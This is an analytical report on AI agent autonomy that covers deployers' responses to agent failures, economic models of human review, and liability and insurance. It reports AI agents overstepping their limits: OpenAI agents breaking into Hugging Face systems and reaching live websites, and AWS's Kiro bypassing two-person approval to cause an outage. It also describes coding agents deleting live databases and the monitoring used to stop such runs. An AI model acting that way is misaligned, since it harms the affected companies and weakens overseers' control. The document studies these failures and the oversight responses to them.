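OpenAI has stopped its own agents several times after failures. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught, so the company paused access to it and used the failures to build new tests.

OpenAI models taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it carried out smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI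 introduced. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. People oversee the run and can stop it, but an agent could keep going for up to an hour after the system first detects trouble.

The broadest pause came in September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot service on September 20. OpenAI had meant the agent to work only with a stored copy of the web. It first stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that, over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and in one case had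 reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the original incident. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training now takes place in offline environments. Blocking the internet only enforces the limit OpenAI had already intended for the agent that reached the chatbot, but it reduces access for any training that used live websites.

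The pause withdrew all autonomy from the models it covered, but it lasted less than two weeks and restricted OpenAI's own research rather than the agents its customers use. A lab can stop a training run without disrupting customers, while a retailer that switches off its refund agent has to find people to do the work right away. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so the company seems to regard short stops as a normal part of development.

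### What happened to permissions afterwards

After a failure, a deployer can reduce an agent's autonomy by requiring human approval for more actions, shortening its runs or switching it off. The deployer can instead narrow the agent's access and let it work as independently as before within the new limits, or change nothing.

The clearest case of a company returning to human approval is AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025 it assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues report that AWS tightened its review requirements only after this outage, which was at least the second such disruption within months.

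| Failure | Response | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Separates development databases from live ones | Narrower access, same autonomy |
| AISI's test agents act against real people | Limits internet access and adds live monitoring | Narrower access, same autonomy |
| OpenAI's training agent reaches the internet | Pauses for 11 days, then trains offline | Autonomy withdrawn briefly, then narrower access |
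| AWS's agent causes a 13-hour outage | Tightens human review | Autonomy withdrawn for some changes |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaves erratically | Caps the length of sessions | Shorter runs |
| Figma's design tool imitates Apple's weather app | Disables the feature | Autonomy withdrawn |

The last two rows involve systems with little power to act, so the first four matter more for a forecast. In three of those, the lasting change was to what the agent could access rather than how often it had to ask for approval. This makes sense when the agent never needed the access. A coding agent can do most of its work without touching a live database, so its owner loses very little by removing that access. Approving every command takes up someone's time all day, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it often fails to stop a dangerous one.

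Four cases can't establish how deployers usually respond, and these four are not a fair sample. Companies announce new safeguards when a failure has embarrassed them in public, but have nothing to announce when they leave their settings alone. The datasets don't fill this gap, since the sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't show how any safeguard performed. To find out how often deployers change nothing, researchers would have to compare agents' permissions before and after a failure across a sample of affected deployers.

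Even a well-publicised failure doesn't always slow the move away from human approval. The AI Incident Database lists three cases, dated July 30, 2026, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. About two weeks later, Anthropic made auto mode the default on Claude Code's individual and Team plans. The failures weren't direct evidence against the change, because Claude Code's users aren't running hacking tests with the safeguards off. But Anthropic evidently didn't see them as a reason to keep asking people to approve each action. Some of its customers may have been more cautious. The fall in VentureBeat's August survey came at about this time, though nothing directly connects it to these events.

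Most of the known failures have also done little lasting harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the harm in their cases was usually limited or easy to reverse, because agents still worked mainly with code and data that people could restore from backups. They expect the same behaviour to do much more damage once agents have access to larger sums of money and to critical infrastructure. A company that has lost an afternoon restoring a database may only tighten the agent's access. It is much harder to predict from these cases how the company would react to a large, irreversible loss, and one such loss could reduce autonomy more than hundreds of recoverable ones.

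## Economic models of when to stop checking

A retailer that has recovered from a batch of mistaken refunds by its AI agent still has to decide how many future refunds an employee should check. Checking more of them catches more of the agent's mistakes but costs more in wages. Economic models help identify the changes in cost and reliability that would lead a sensible firm to check less, though they can't predict what a particular firm will do.

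### How many refunds to check

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the choice as a formula. Let a be the share of actions the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and b a measure of how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is

(1 − a)c + a·h(1 + b·a)

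The first part is the cost of review, and the second is the harm from whatever isn't reviewed. Harm per action grows with a because one unnoticed error can lead to others. In the book's example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page that contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

Suppose the retailer lets slightly more refunds through unchecked. For each one it saves c and takes on the direct harm h. It also takes on 2·b·h·a from spreading errors, half because the new refund is exposed to mistakes in the other unchecked refunds and half because they are now exposed to mistakes in it. The retailer should keep going until the saving equals the added harm, or c = h + 2·b·h·a. Solving for a gives the best level of autonomy:

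a* = (c − h) / (2bh)

If h is at least c, the retailer should check everything. If h is at most c/(1 + 2b), it should check nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues overlook the second case and write that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when errors spread.

Suppose a review costs $2, or four minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, and each error costs $160. The table uses b = 1.5, the value in the book's example.

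| Agent's error rate | Expected harm per unchecked refund | Best share left unchecked | Cost per refund at that share | Cost if all are checked | Cost if none are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.60 | 8% | $1.98 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | 50% | $1.70 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.25% | $0.40 | 100% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

The retailer should check everything while the error rate is above 1.25%, and nothing once it is below about 0.31%. A fourfold drop in the error rate therefore takes the agent from no autonomy to full autonomy. If errors spread less, the change is more abrupt, and if they don't spread at all, the best policy switches from checking everything to checking nothing at a single error rate.

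At an error rate of 1%, the best policy saves less than two cents per refund compared with checking everything, and few managers would rewrite their procedures for that. At 0.25%, it saves a dollar. Firms could therefore leave agents' permissions unchanged through several rounds of improvement and then loosen them quickly, in which case a forecast of autonomy based on recent trends would be too low.

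The right level of autonomy depends just as much on the cost of an error. If one error cost $16,000, the retailer should allow no autonomy until the agent made fewer than one error in 8,000 actions, and full autonomy only below one in 32,000. A firm might therefore give the same agent full autonomy over small refunds and none over large contracts. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. They add that the law may require review of some actions regardless of cost, and that a firm with too few reviewers must either hire more or accept more harm.

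Their other rule of thumb is less useful. They borrow a result from information security to argue that a firm should spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls. But under their own formula, at an error rate of 0.5%, the retailer would spend $1.00 per refund on review, which is half the $2.00 of harm expected without review.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody has measured h or b for agents in real use, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, and small errors in h matter. They give 78% autonomy for an agent whose harm is "a third" of the review cost, but 78% is the result for a ratio of 0.3, and an actual third gives 67%. A retailer that carefully checked 1,000 refunds should expect about five errors if the true rate is 0.5%, and two or three if it is 0.25%. Chance could easily produce that difference, yet the retailer should check half the refunds at the higher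 rate and none at the lower. A careful firm may therefore keep reviewing for a while to find out whether it can stop.

### When reviewers miss most errors

The formula also assumes that a reviewer catches every error. If she catches only a fraction q, and errors don't spread, review costs c and prevents q·h of harm, so it pays only if q·h is greater than c. If q is 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, h must exceed about 7.4 times the cost of review. A $2 review of refunds would then pay only at an error rate above 9%. At an error rate of 1%, the retailer would pay $2 to prevent 22 cents of harm.

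Retail employees may well catch more than those testers did. A careless click is also much cheaper than a four-minute review. At three seconds, it costs about 2.5 cents in wages, so preventing 22 cents of harm would make it worthwhile. This may partly explain why approval buttons remain in use even where people press them almost automatically.

Waiting for approval often costs more than paying the reviewer. An agent that needs approval stops until somebody gives it, and Vorwerck observes that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The cost of waiting grows as agents get faster, even if the reviewer's wage stays the same.

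Automated review changes both the benefit and the cost of checking. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in August Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for the extra computing it uses. If a check is nearly free, almost any expected harm justifies it. Economic pressure therefore favours replacing human review with software, which raises granted autonomy, more than it favours removing review altogether.

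Weak reviewers also limit the quality a firm can reach. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of an agent's work that people must check to meet a target:

share checked = (target success rate − agent's success rate) / (agent's error rate × q)

If the refund agent is right 99% of the time and the retailer wants 99.5%, reviewers who catch every error they see must check half the refunds. Reviewers who catch less than half of the errors can't reach the target even if they check every refund.

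Good reviewers create a different problem, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors. Then 90% of the finished work is correct, and a manager who sees only that work may decide the agent is ready to work alone. Without the reviewers, the share of faulty work would rise from 10% to 33%. To avoid this mistake, the retailer has to record the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them. Some firms that loosen control by 2031 will probably find they have made this mistake and bring reviewers back.

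### Cheap work and expensive checking

In the models so far, the cost of a human review has been fixed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify it, and that this will push firms towards deploying work nobody has checked.

In their model, a firm automates a task when the agent's cost is below a worker's wage. More computing power and more recorded knowledge bring that cost down. The firm has the result verified only if doing so costs less than its verification budget, and

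cost of verification = wage × time until the truth comes out / reviewer's experience

A programmer learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good investment. More computing power doesn't shorten that wait or make the reviewer more experienced. As agents improve, more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "runaway risk zone".

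Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so if agents take over junior jobs, fewer people become experts. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps agents do more of the experts' work.

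Firms in the runaway risk zone still have a reason to deploy, because they get the output immediately while errors appear later and often hurt someone else. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots, so the check would make a firm more confident without making it much safer. That worry is reasonable when both come from the same developer, but people can share those blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had allowed.

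The verification formula overstates the cost of checking for many jobs. It counts the reviewer's wage for the whole time until the outcome is known, on the grounds that she remains responsible until then. But a retailer can wait a month for customer complaints without paying anyone to watch. It can also check a sample, test the agent on old cases or make payments easy to reverse. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools lower the cost of verification, so the dispute is over how fast firms can improve them.

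*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. The Claude Code team, which keeps its code elsewhere, faces similar pressure and no longer tries to have a person read every line. It aims to use as little human time as it can without causing more incidents or more changes that have to be undone. Most changes should need at most one person, who can be the author of the change.

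Agents test and review each change, and software then assigns it zero, one or two human approvers. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code. New features go to Anthropic's staff before the public, and the team can switch them off quickly. From June to September, the number of changes the team made more than doubled, and the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%.

This is strong evidence that one team could read less without visibly losing quality. But if changes exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes still rose by 20%. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed. Software is unusually easy to test and undo, so a hospital or a law firm couldn't copy most of this process.

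### Workers who stop checking too soon

Workers may not check an AI agent's work even when their firm wants them to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. She weighs her chance of success against her own effort, while her employer puts more weight on success and less on her effort.

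In the paper's example, the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her employer, who values each unit of effort she saves at 0.3 units. If she is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, handing over the task lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. This lowers her expected payoff by 1.4 units, so she hands over any task that would take her more than 1.4 units of effort. Her employer's expected loss from the lower success rate is 2.6 units. No task in the example takes more than 5 units of effort, so the employer gains at most 1.5 units from the effort she saves and is worse off on average whenever she hands over a task.

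A better AI can make this worse. Suppose a worker currently does a task herself, and it takes one unit of effort. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, she loses only 0.7 units by handing the task over, less than the effort she saves, so she stops doing it and doesn't check the result. The task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though the AI has improved and she has judged her own interests correctly.

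The worker also switches all at once, delegating either every task of a given kind or none, because each one she delegates brings her the same net gain or loss. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if delegating more of the work carries a growing cost, but workers still delegate more than their employer would want.

The same model gives a reason to keep review, because workers who are good at finding errors do best by delegating and then checking, and their employer usually gains too. An employer that can observe checking can reward it directly, which makes checked delegation more common in the model. Paying workers more for success and buying a better AI both have mixed effects.

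The model is supported by little real data. Huang and colleagues examine the record of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both with and without AI. She matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases when working alone and 39% with the AI, but she spent about a third less time with the AI. This is consistent with a worker giving up some accuracy to save effort, but the difference in accuracy amounts to two X-rays.

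*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, gives broader but indirect support. It found that developers who let coding agents work more autonomously did not make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 combinations of work and action, those who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without looking closely, and greater autonomy never went with significantly greater use of safeguards. The correlations were weak to moderate and don't establish causation, and some of these developers may have had good reason to trust their agents. Still, effective autonomy seems to rise fastest where people have already granted the most.

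### Taking control back after a cluster of errors

A fixed share of unchecked work may be the wrong target if an agent's errors come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then base its next decision on the result. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, a kind of mathematical model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. In words,

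current rate of incidents = background rate + extra risk from each past incident

where the extra risk fades with time. If each incident triggers half an incident more on average, one initial error leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 incidents in total. If each triggers 0.8, the total is 5. Stopping an error early is therefore worth much more when errors cluster strongly.

A supervisor in the model can leave the agent alone or take over. Taking over costs more, but it lets her check the work and make one error less likely to lead to another. Each handover also has a cost. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a good policy in a simulated project. Under that policy, the supervisor took control after incidents and tended to hand it back after a while without any. This did better than leaving either the agent or the supervisor in charge throughout.

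In projects that started with the agent in charge, the supervisor was in control for only 0.9% of the time when clustering was half as strong as in the baseline, 46.4% at the baseline strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. The fixed cost of human control mattered as much. Raising it from 25% below the baseline to 25% above cut the supervisor's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. When handovers became more expensive, whoever started in control tended to keep it, so default settings could matter even to a supervisor who is free to change them.

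All these percentages come from a simulation that assumes supervisors notice incidents promptly and that checking works. The evidence that real agents' errors cluster is more tentative. Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two collections of agent records, but one test set contained only 52 incidents. Some sessions may also be harder than others, which would produce clusters even if no error caused another.

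Claude Code already uses a crude version of the idea when it returns to manual approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row. OpenAI's pauses in training followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. If such temporary returns to human control become common, agents in 2031 could work alone most of the time and still lose their autonomy many times a year. A survey that recorded only whether a firm had ever taken back control would then misleadingly suggest that agents were losing autonomy overall.

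### Measured returns to less review

Firms have little direct evidence of what they gain by checking less. The most relevant figure is from Anthropic's comparison of its business customers, in which auto mode users submitted about 25% more code changes. A gain that large from changing one setting would be hard for a manager to ignore.

But Anthropic didn't assign people to auto mode at random. Its most productive or enthusiastic users may have been the first to turn it on, and they might have submitted more changes anyway. People could also have split their work into smaller changes. The true effect is probably positive, since removing interruptions saves time, but it could be well below 25%.

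After a change is submitted, someone may still have to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. If reviewing time rises in proportion to the number of rounds, 25% more changes would take about 40% more reviewing time (1.25 × 1.118). The person submitting the changes benefits from the speed, while her colleagues do the extra reviewing. They can respond by reading less carefully, and the same paper cites research showing that many AI-written changes receive no review.

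Firms may also hope to save money by employing fewer people. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at businesses with revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using agents and other automation. About 80% reported cutting staff. Businesses with high returns from the technology were about as likely to report cuts as those with modest or negative returns, so cutting jobs didn't by itself deliver returns.

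The survey can't show that cuts never help. It took place in the third quarter of 2025, when agents were much less capable, and it covered many kinds of automation and job. Gartner also recommends investing in the people who guide these systems instead, and it sells advice on how to do that. But the survey's result fits the refund formula. Dismissing a reviewer saves her wage, but if the agent isn't reliable enough, the extra harm from unchecked refunds can cost more than her wage, and the firm may also lose the person who would have noticed that harm.

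For now, the evidence that firms gain from faster work looks stronger than the evidence that they gain from a smaller payroll. A firm that wants speed has a reason to remove approvals from routine steps, but it can keep the same employees to review finished work.

### Who gains from speed and who bears the harm

The refund formula gives the best policy for the retailer only if h includes all the harm the agent does, and often it won't. If the agent pays a dishonest customer, the retailer loses money. If it wrongly refuses an honest one, the customer loses $90 and the retailer keeps it. The retailer's accounts will show wrongful payments much more clearly than wrongful refusals.

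Suppose the agent makes errors 1% of the time and each does $160 of harm in total, but the retailer bears only part of it. The retailer then chooses its level of autonomy by looking at its own costs:

| Share of harm the retailer bears | Share of refunds it leaves unchecked | Retailer's cost per refund | Harm to others per refund | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | $1.98 | $0.00 | $1.98 |
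| Half | 50% | $1.70 | $0.70 | $2.40 |
| A quarter | 100% | $1.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. Autonomy rises from 8% to 100% only because other people pay for more of its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues describe this problem, in which firms keep the gains from unverified agents while society shares the risks. An increase in autonomy is therefore poor evidence that agents have become more reliable.

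Competition can widen the gap. Say two retailers each bear a quarter of the harm. One leaves 8% of refunds unchecked, the level that is best for everyone, and pays about $1.87 per refund. The other checks nothing and pays $1.00. It can use the 87 cents it saves to cut prices and win customers, which pressures the first to stop checking too. If both stop, neither has an advantage, and the total cost of each refund has roughly doubled. Speed adds to the pressure because customers can see at once which shop pays refunds in seconds but may not learn for months which one makes more mistakes.

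Competition encourages checking when customers can recognise bad work and leave. A payroll company whose agent underpays people will soon hear about it from the employers who hired it. Firms that bear most of the losses from their own mistakes also gain nothing by being careless, because those that spend less on checking pay more for mistakes. The pressure to stop checking is strongest where harm is slow to appear, hard to trace to an agent and likely to fall on outsiders. Legal liability could reduce that pressure by making deployers pay for more of the harm. In this example, a retailer that had to pay for all of it would go back to checking 92% of its refunds.

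## Liability and insurance

The law seldom makes a retailer pay for all the harm its agent causes. The retailer, the agent's developer and the customer may each bear part of a loss, and an insurer may cover some of the retailer's share.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Nobody can sue an agent, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The deployer is usually the first to face a claim. If the retailer promised refunds for broken goods, its contract obliges it to pay the customer with the broken lamp her $90, whatever its agent decided. Where no contract settles the matter, people can sue for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A retailer that let an untested agent send customers' addresses to strangers would probably have failed to take ordinary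 care. If it had tested the agent thoroughly, it might have met that standard, and the customers would then bear their own losses.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early example, though it involved a chatbot that couldn't take actions. Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly answered that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, and the airline then refused his claim. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost to the airline at CAD 812. The decision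 doesn't bind other courts, but a retailer whose agent wrongly refuses refunds would have trouble winning with Air Canada's argument.

The retailer could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the AI, but their contract will probably limit the amount. OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. A retailer that spends $20,000 a year on the service and loses $500,000 could recover at most 4% of its loss. CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, though several will cover customers against intellectual property claims. Even large companies often accept these caps because they have only a few advanced models to choose from.

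Deployers can in turn pass losses on to their clients. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. A bank with such terms has less to lose by giving its agent more autonomy, although clients who lose money may leave.

Some disputes from 2025 and 2026 involve much larger sums and less settled law. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, because employers that used the software rejected him. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that the case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025, which lets other applicants join but does not establish that Workday discriminated. If Mobley wins, suppliers of AI may have to share liability with the companies that deploy it.

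Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, so it is in a weaker position than a customer with a contract. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but CSIS reports that OpenAI has not agreed.

In principle, negligence law can encourage as much checking as a rule that makes the retailer pay for every error. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, the best policy was to check 92% of refunds. If courts treated that as reasonable care, the retailer would spend a little over $1.80 per refund on checking and owe nothing for the remaining errors. If it checked nothing, it could owe $4.00 per refund. But this works only if the retailer knows how much checking a court would expect. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that CSIS cites, found that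 people harmed by AI in the UK must usually prove negligence, although the AI industry has no settled standard of care. A cautious company may therefore check too much, while a less scrupulous one may check very little and bet that nobody can prove it should have done more.

### California's AB 316

In California, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

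The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. If the refund agent falsely accuses a customer of fraud, the retailer can't escape liability by showing that no employee was involved. It can still try to show that it tested the agent well, or that the developer was more at fault.

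California's AB 316 bars companies from defending themselves in court by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. If that defense worked, companies could reduce their liability by giving agents more autonomy, since an employee who approves an action is easier to blame than one who never saw it. The law removes that incentive in California, but it doesn't require anyone to check an agent's work. It probably has little effect on what agents are permitted to do, especially since Air Canada's similar argument about its chatbot failed without any special law.

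### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software, including AI systems. People can still bring claims under contract or for negligence.

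Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. All 27 member states must write them into national law by December 9. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafted legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had no bill before parliament five days before the deadline. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has implemented it, so the new rights will start at different times in different countries.

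Two of the changes make it easier to win a case about an agent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an accessible form. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. A customer who can't reconstruct why an agent acted as it did may therefore still have a case. Januschewsky adds that faulty updates and missing security updates can make a manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software.

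But the directive leaves out most of the losses that agents are known to have caused. It covers people's injuries, damage to their property and the loss of their personal data, but, as ActuIA points out, not lost money. A customer whom an agent wrongly refuses a refund would need to use contract law, as would a company whose coding agent deletes its business database. The directive would be a better fit for a family whose photographs an agent deleted.

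The directive also puts most of the burden on whoever makes an agent or sells it under its own brand, rather than on, say, a retailer that only uses one to handle refunds. The directive may therefore affect autonomy mainly through developers, who could respond with more cautious default settings. Many users keep the defaults, so this could matter a good deal.

The response may not be large. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, argues that the reform keeps the limitations that made the 1985 directive largely ineffective. Few cases were brought under the old directive, and fewer succeeded. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but formally withdrew it in July 2025. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

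### How ordinary insurance came to cover AI

A company that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes can insure against some of them. Commercial general liability insurance covers claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as libel. Errors and omissions insurance covers financial losses that a company's professional or technical mistakes cause its clients. Cyber insurance covers events such as data breaches and ransomware attacks.

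Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". For example, the law firm Fenwick describes a cyber policy that could cover a data breach involving an AI system. The insurer may have neither asked whether its customer used AI nor charged for the risk.

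*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), argues that this leaves insurers exposed to large risks they haven't priced. The report found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may lie in silent cover, as Rosanes (2026) writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped to write the report, but AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it profits if insurers and their customers come to see ordinary policies as inadequate.

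Silent cover can be unreliable. If an agent causes a loss, the deployer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the deployer gave the agent too much access. Their insurers can then argue about whose policy applies, and a deployer such as a retailer may wait years to learn whether it was insured.

### What form CG 40 47 excludes

In January 2026, insurers gained a standard way to end the silence. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the forms on which many American policies depend, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, describes three of the forms:

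| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That would include the language models behind nearly all of today's agents.

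General liability insurance never covered the money the refund retailer's agent paid out by mistake, so the CG 40 47 exclusion changes nothing for those losses. But if the agent wrote to a customer's bank and falsely accused her of fraud, she might sue for libel, which counts as a personal and advertising injury. An ordinary policy might have paid that claim, but one with CG 40 47 probably wouldn't.

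The exclusion might apply even if an employee had approved the letter. CG 40 48, in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI and makes no exception for actions that a person approved. A company could argue that the injury arose from its employee's decision, but a court would have to agree. The safest way to keep the cover is to stop using generative AI for that job, and adding an approval button does little to preserve it. These exclusions therefore give companies a reason to use less AI, but only a weak reason to supervise it more closely.

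Some exclusions are much broader. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has one that bars cover for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer could invoke it even if a person suing the policyholder only alleged that AI was involved.

It isn't clear how widely these clauses apply in practice. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. But each record covers a single state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can produce 40 records.

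An insurer can also file an exclusion and never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer in the same article expects rapid adoption but says insurers could lose customers by excluding something nearly every business now uses. The founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover and so would benefit from the exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately.

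### Why agents are hard to price

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often customers will make claims and how much each claim will cost, then adding its expenses and a margin for bad years. AI agents make both the frequency and the cost of claims harder to estimate.

Insurers have few past claims to learn from. If 300 customers have gone a year without a claim, the true chance of a claim could still be as high as about 1% a year. For a $100,000 claim, the fair annual premium before expenses could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $1,000. Waiting for more data helps less than usual, because customers may have switched to a different model or given their agents new permissions by the time it arrives.

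The cost of a claim also varies widely. CSIS lists AI-related losses and claims ranging from CAD 812 for Air Canada to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Few of these involved agents, so insurers have even less data to work with.

Correlated errors are a deeper problem, since more data wouldn't remove them. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it will pay about 100 claims in a typical year, or $10 million, and will very rarely pay more than $13 million. But suppose every customer uses the same model, and the only danger is a fault that would hit all of them at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To cover that year, it would need about 77 times the reserves it would need for independent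 losses.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Companies use different models and give them different tools, so one fault is unlikely to harm every customer. But a few developers supply most of the models. Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They conclude that this concentration is the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

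Insurers also know less than their customers about how those customers use AI. Companies with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy cover, and once they have it, they have less reason to be careful. In the refund example, if a policy paid half of all the harm for a fixed premium, the retailer's best choice would be to leave 50% of refunds unchecked instead of 8%. A real policy would probably have a deductible far above $160, so it would affect the retailer's care over rare, large losses more than its care over individual refunds.

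Insurers can limit this problem by asking for evidence, but agents don't always leave much. After an agent built on OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Insurers have a strong interest in detailed logs, which they can use to set premiums and decide whether to pay claims.

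### Cyber losses with no attacker

Most cyber policies are written on the assumption that a loss begins with a security event, such as a thief using a stolen password. An agent can do similar damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it. For example, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups without any outsider having broken in.

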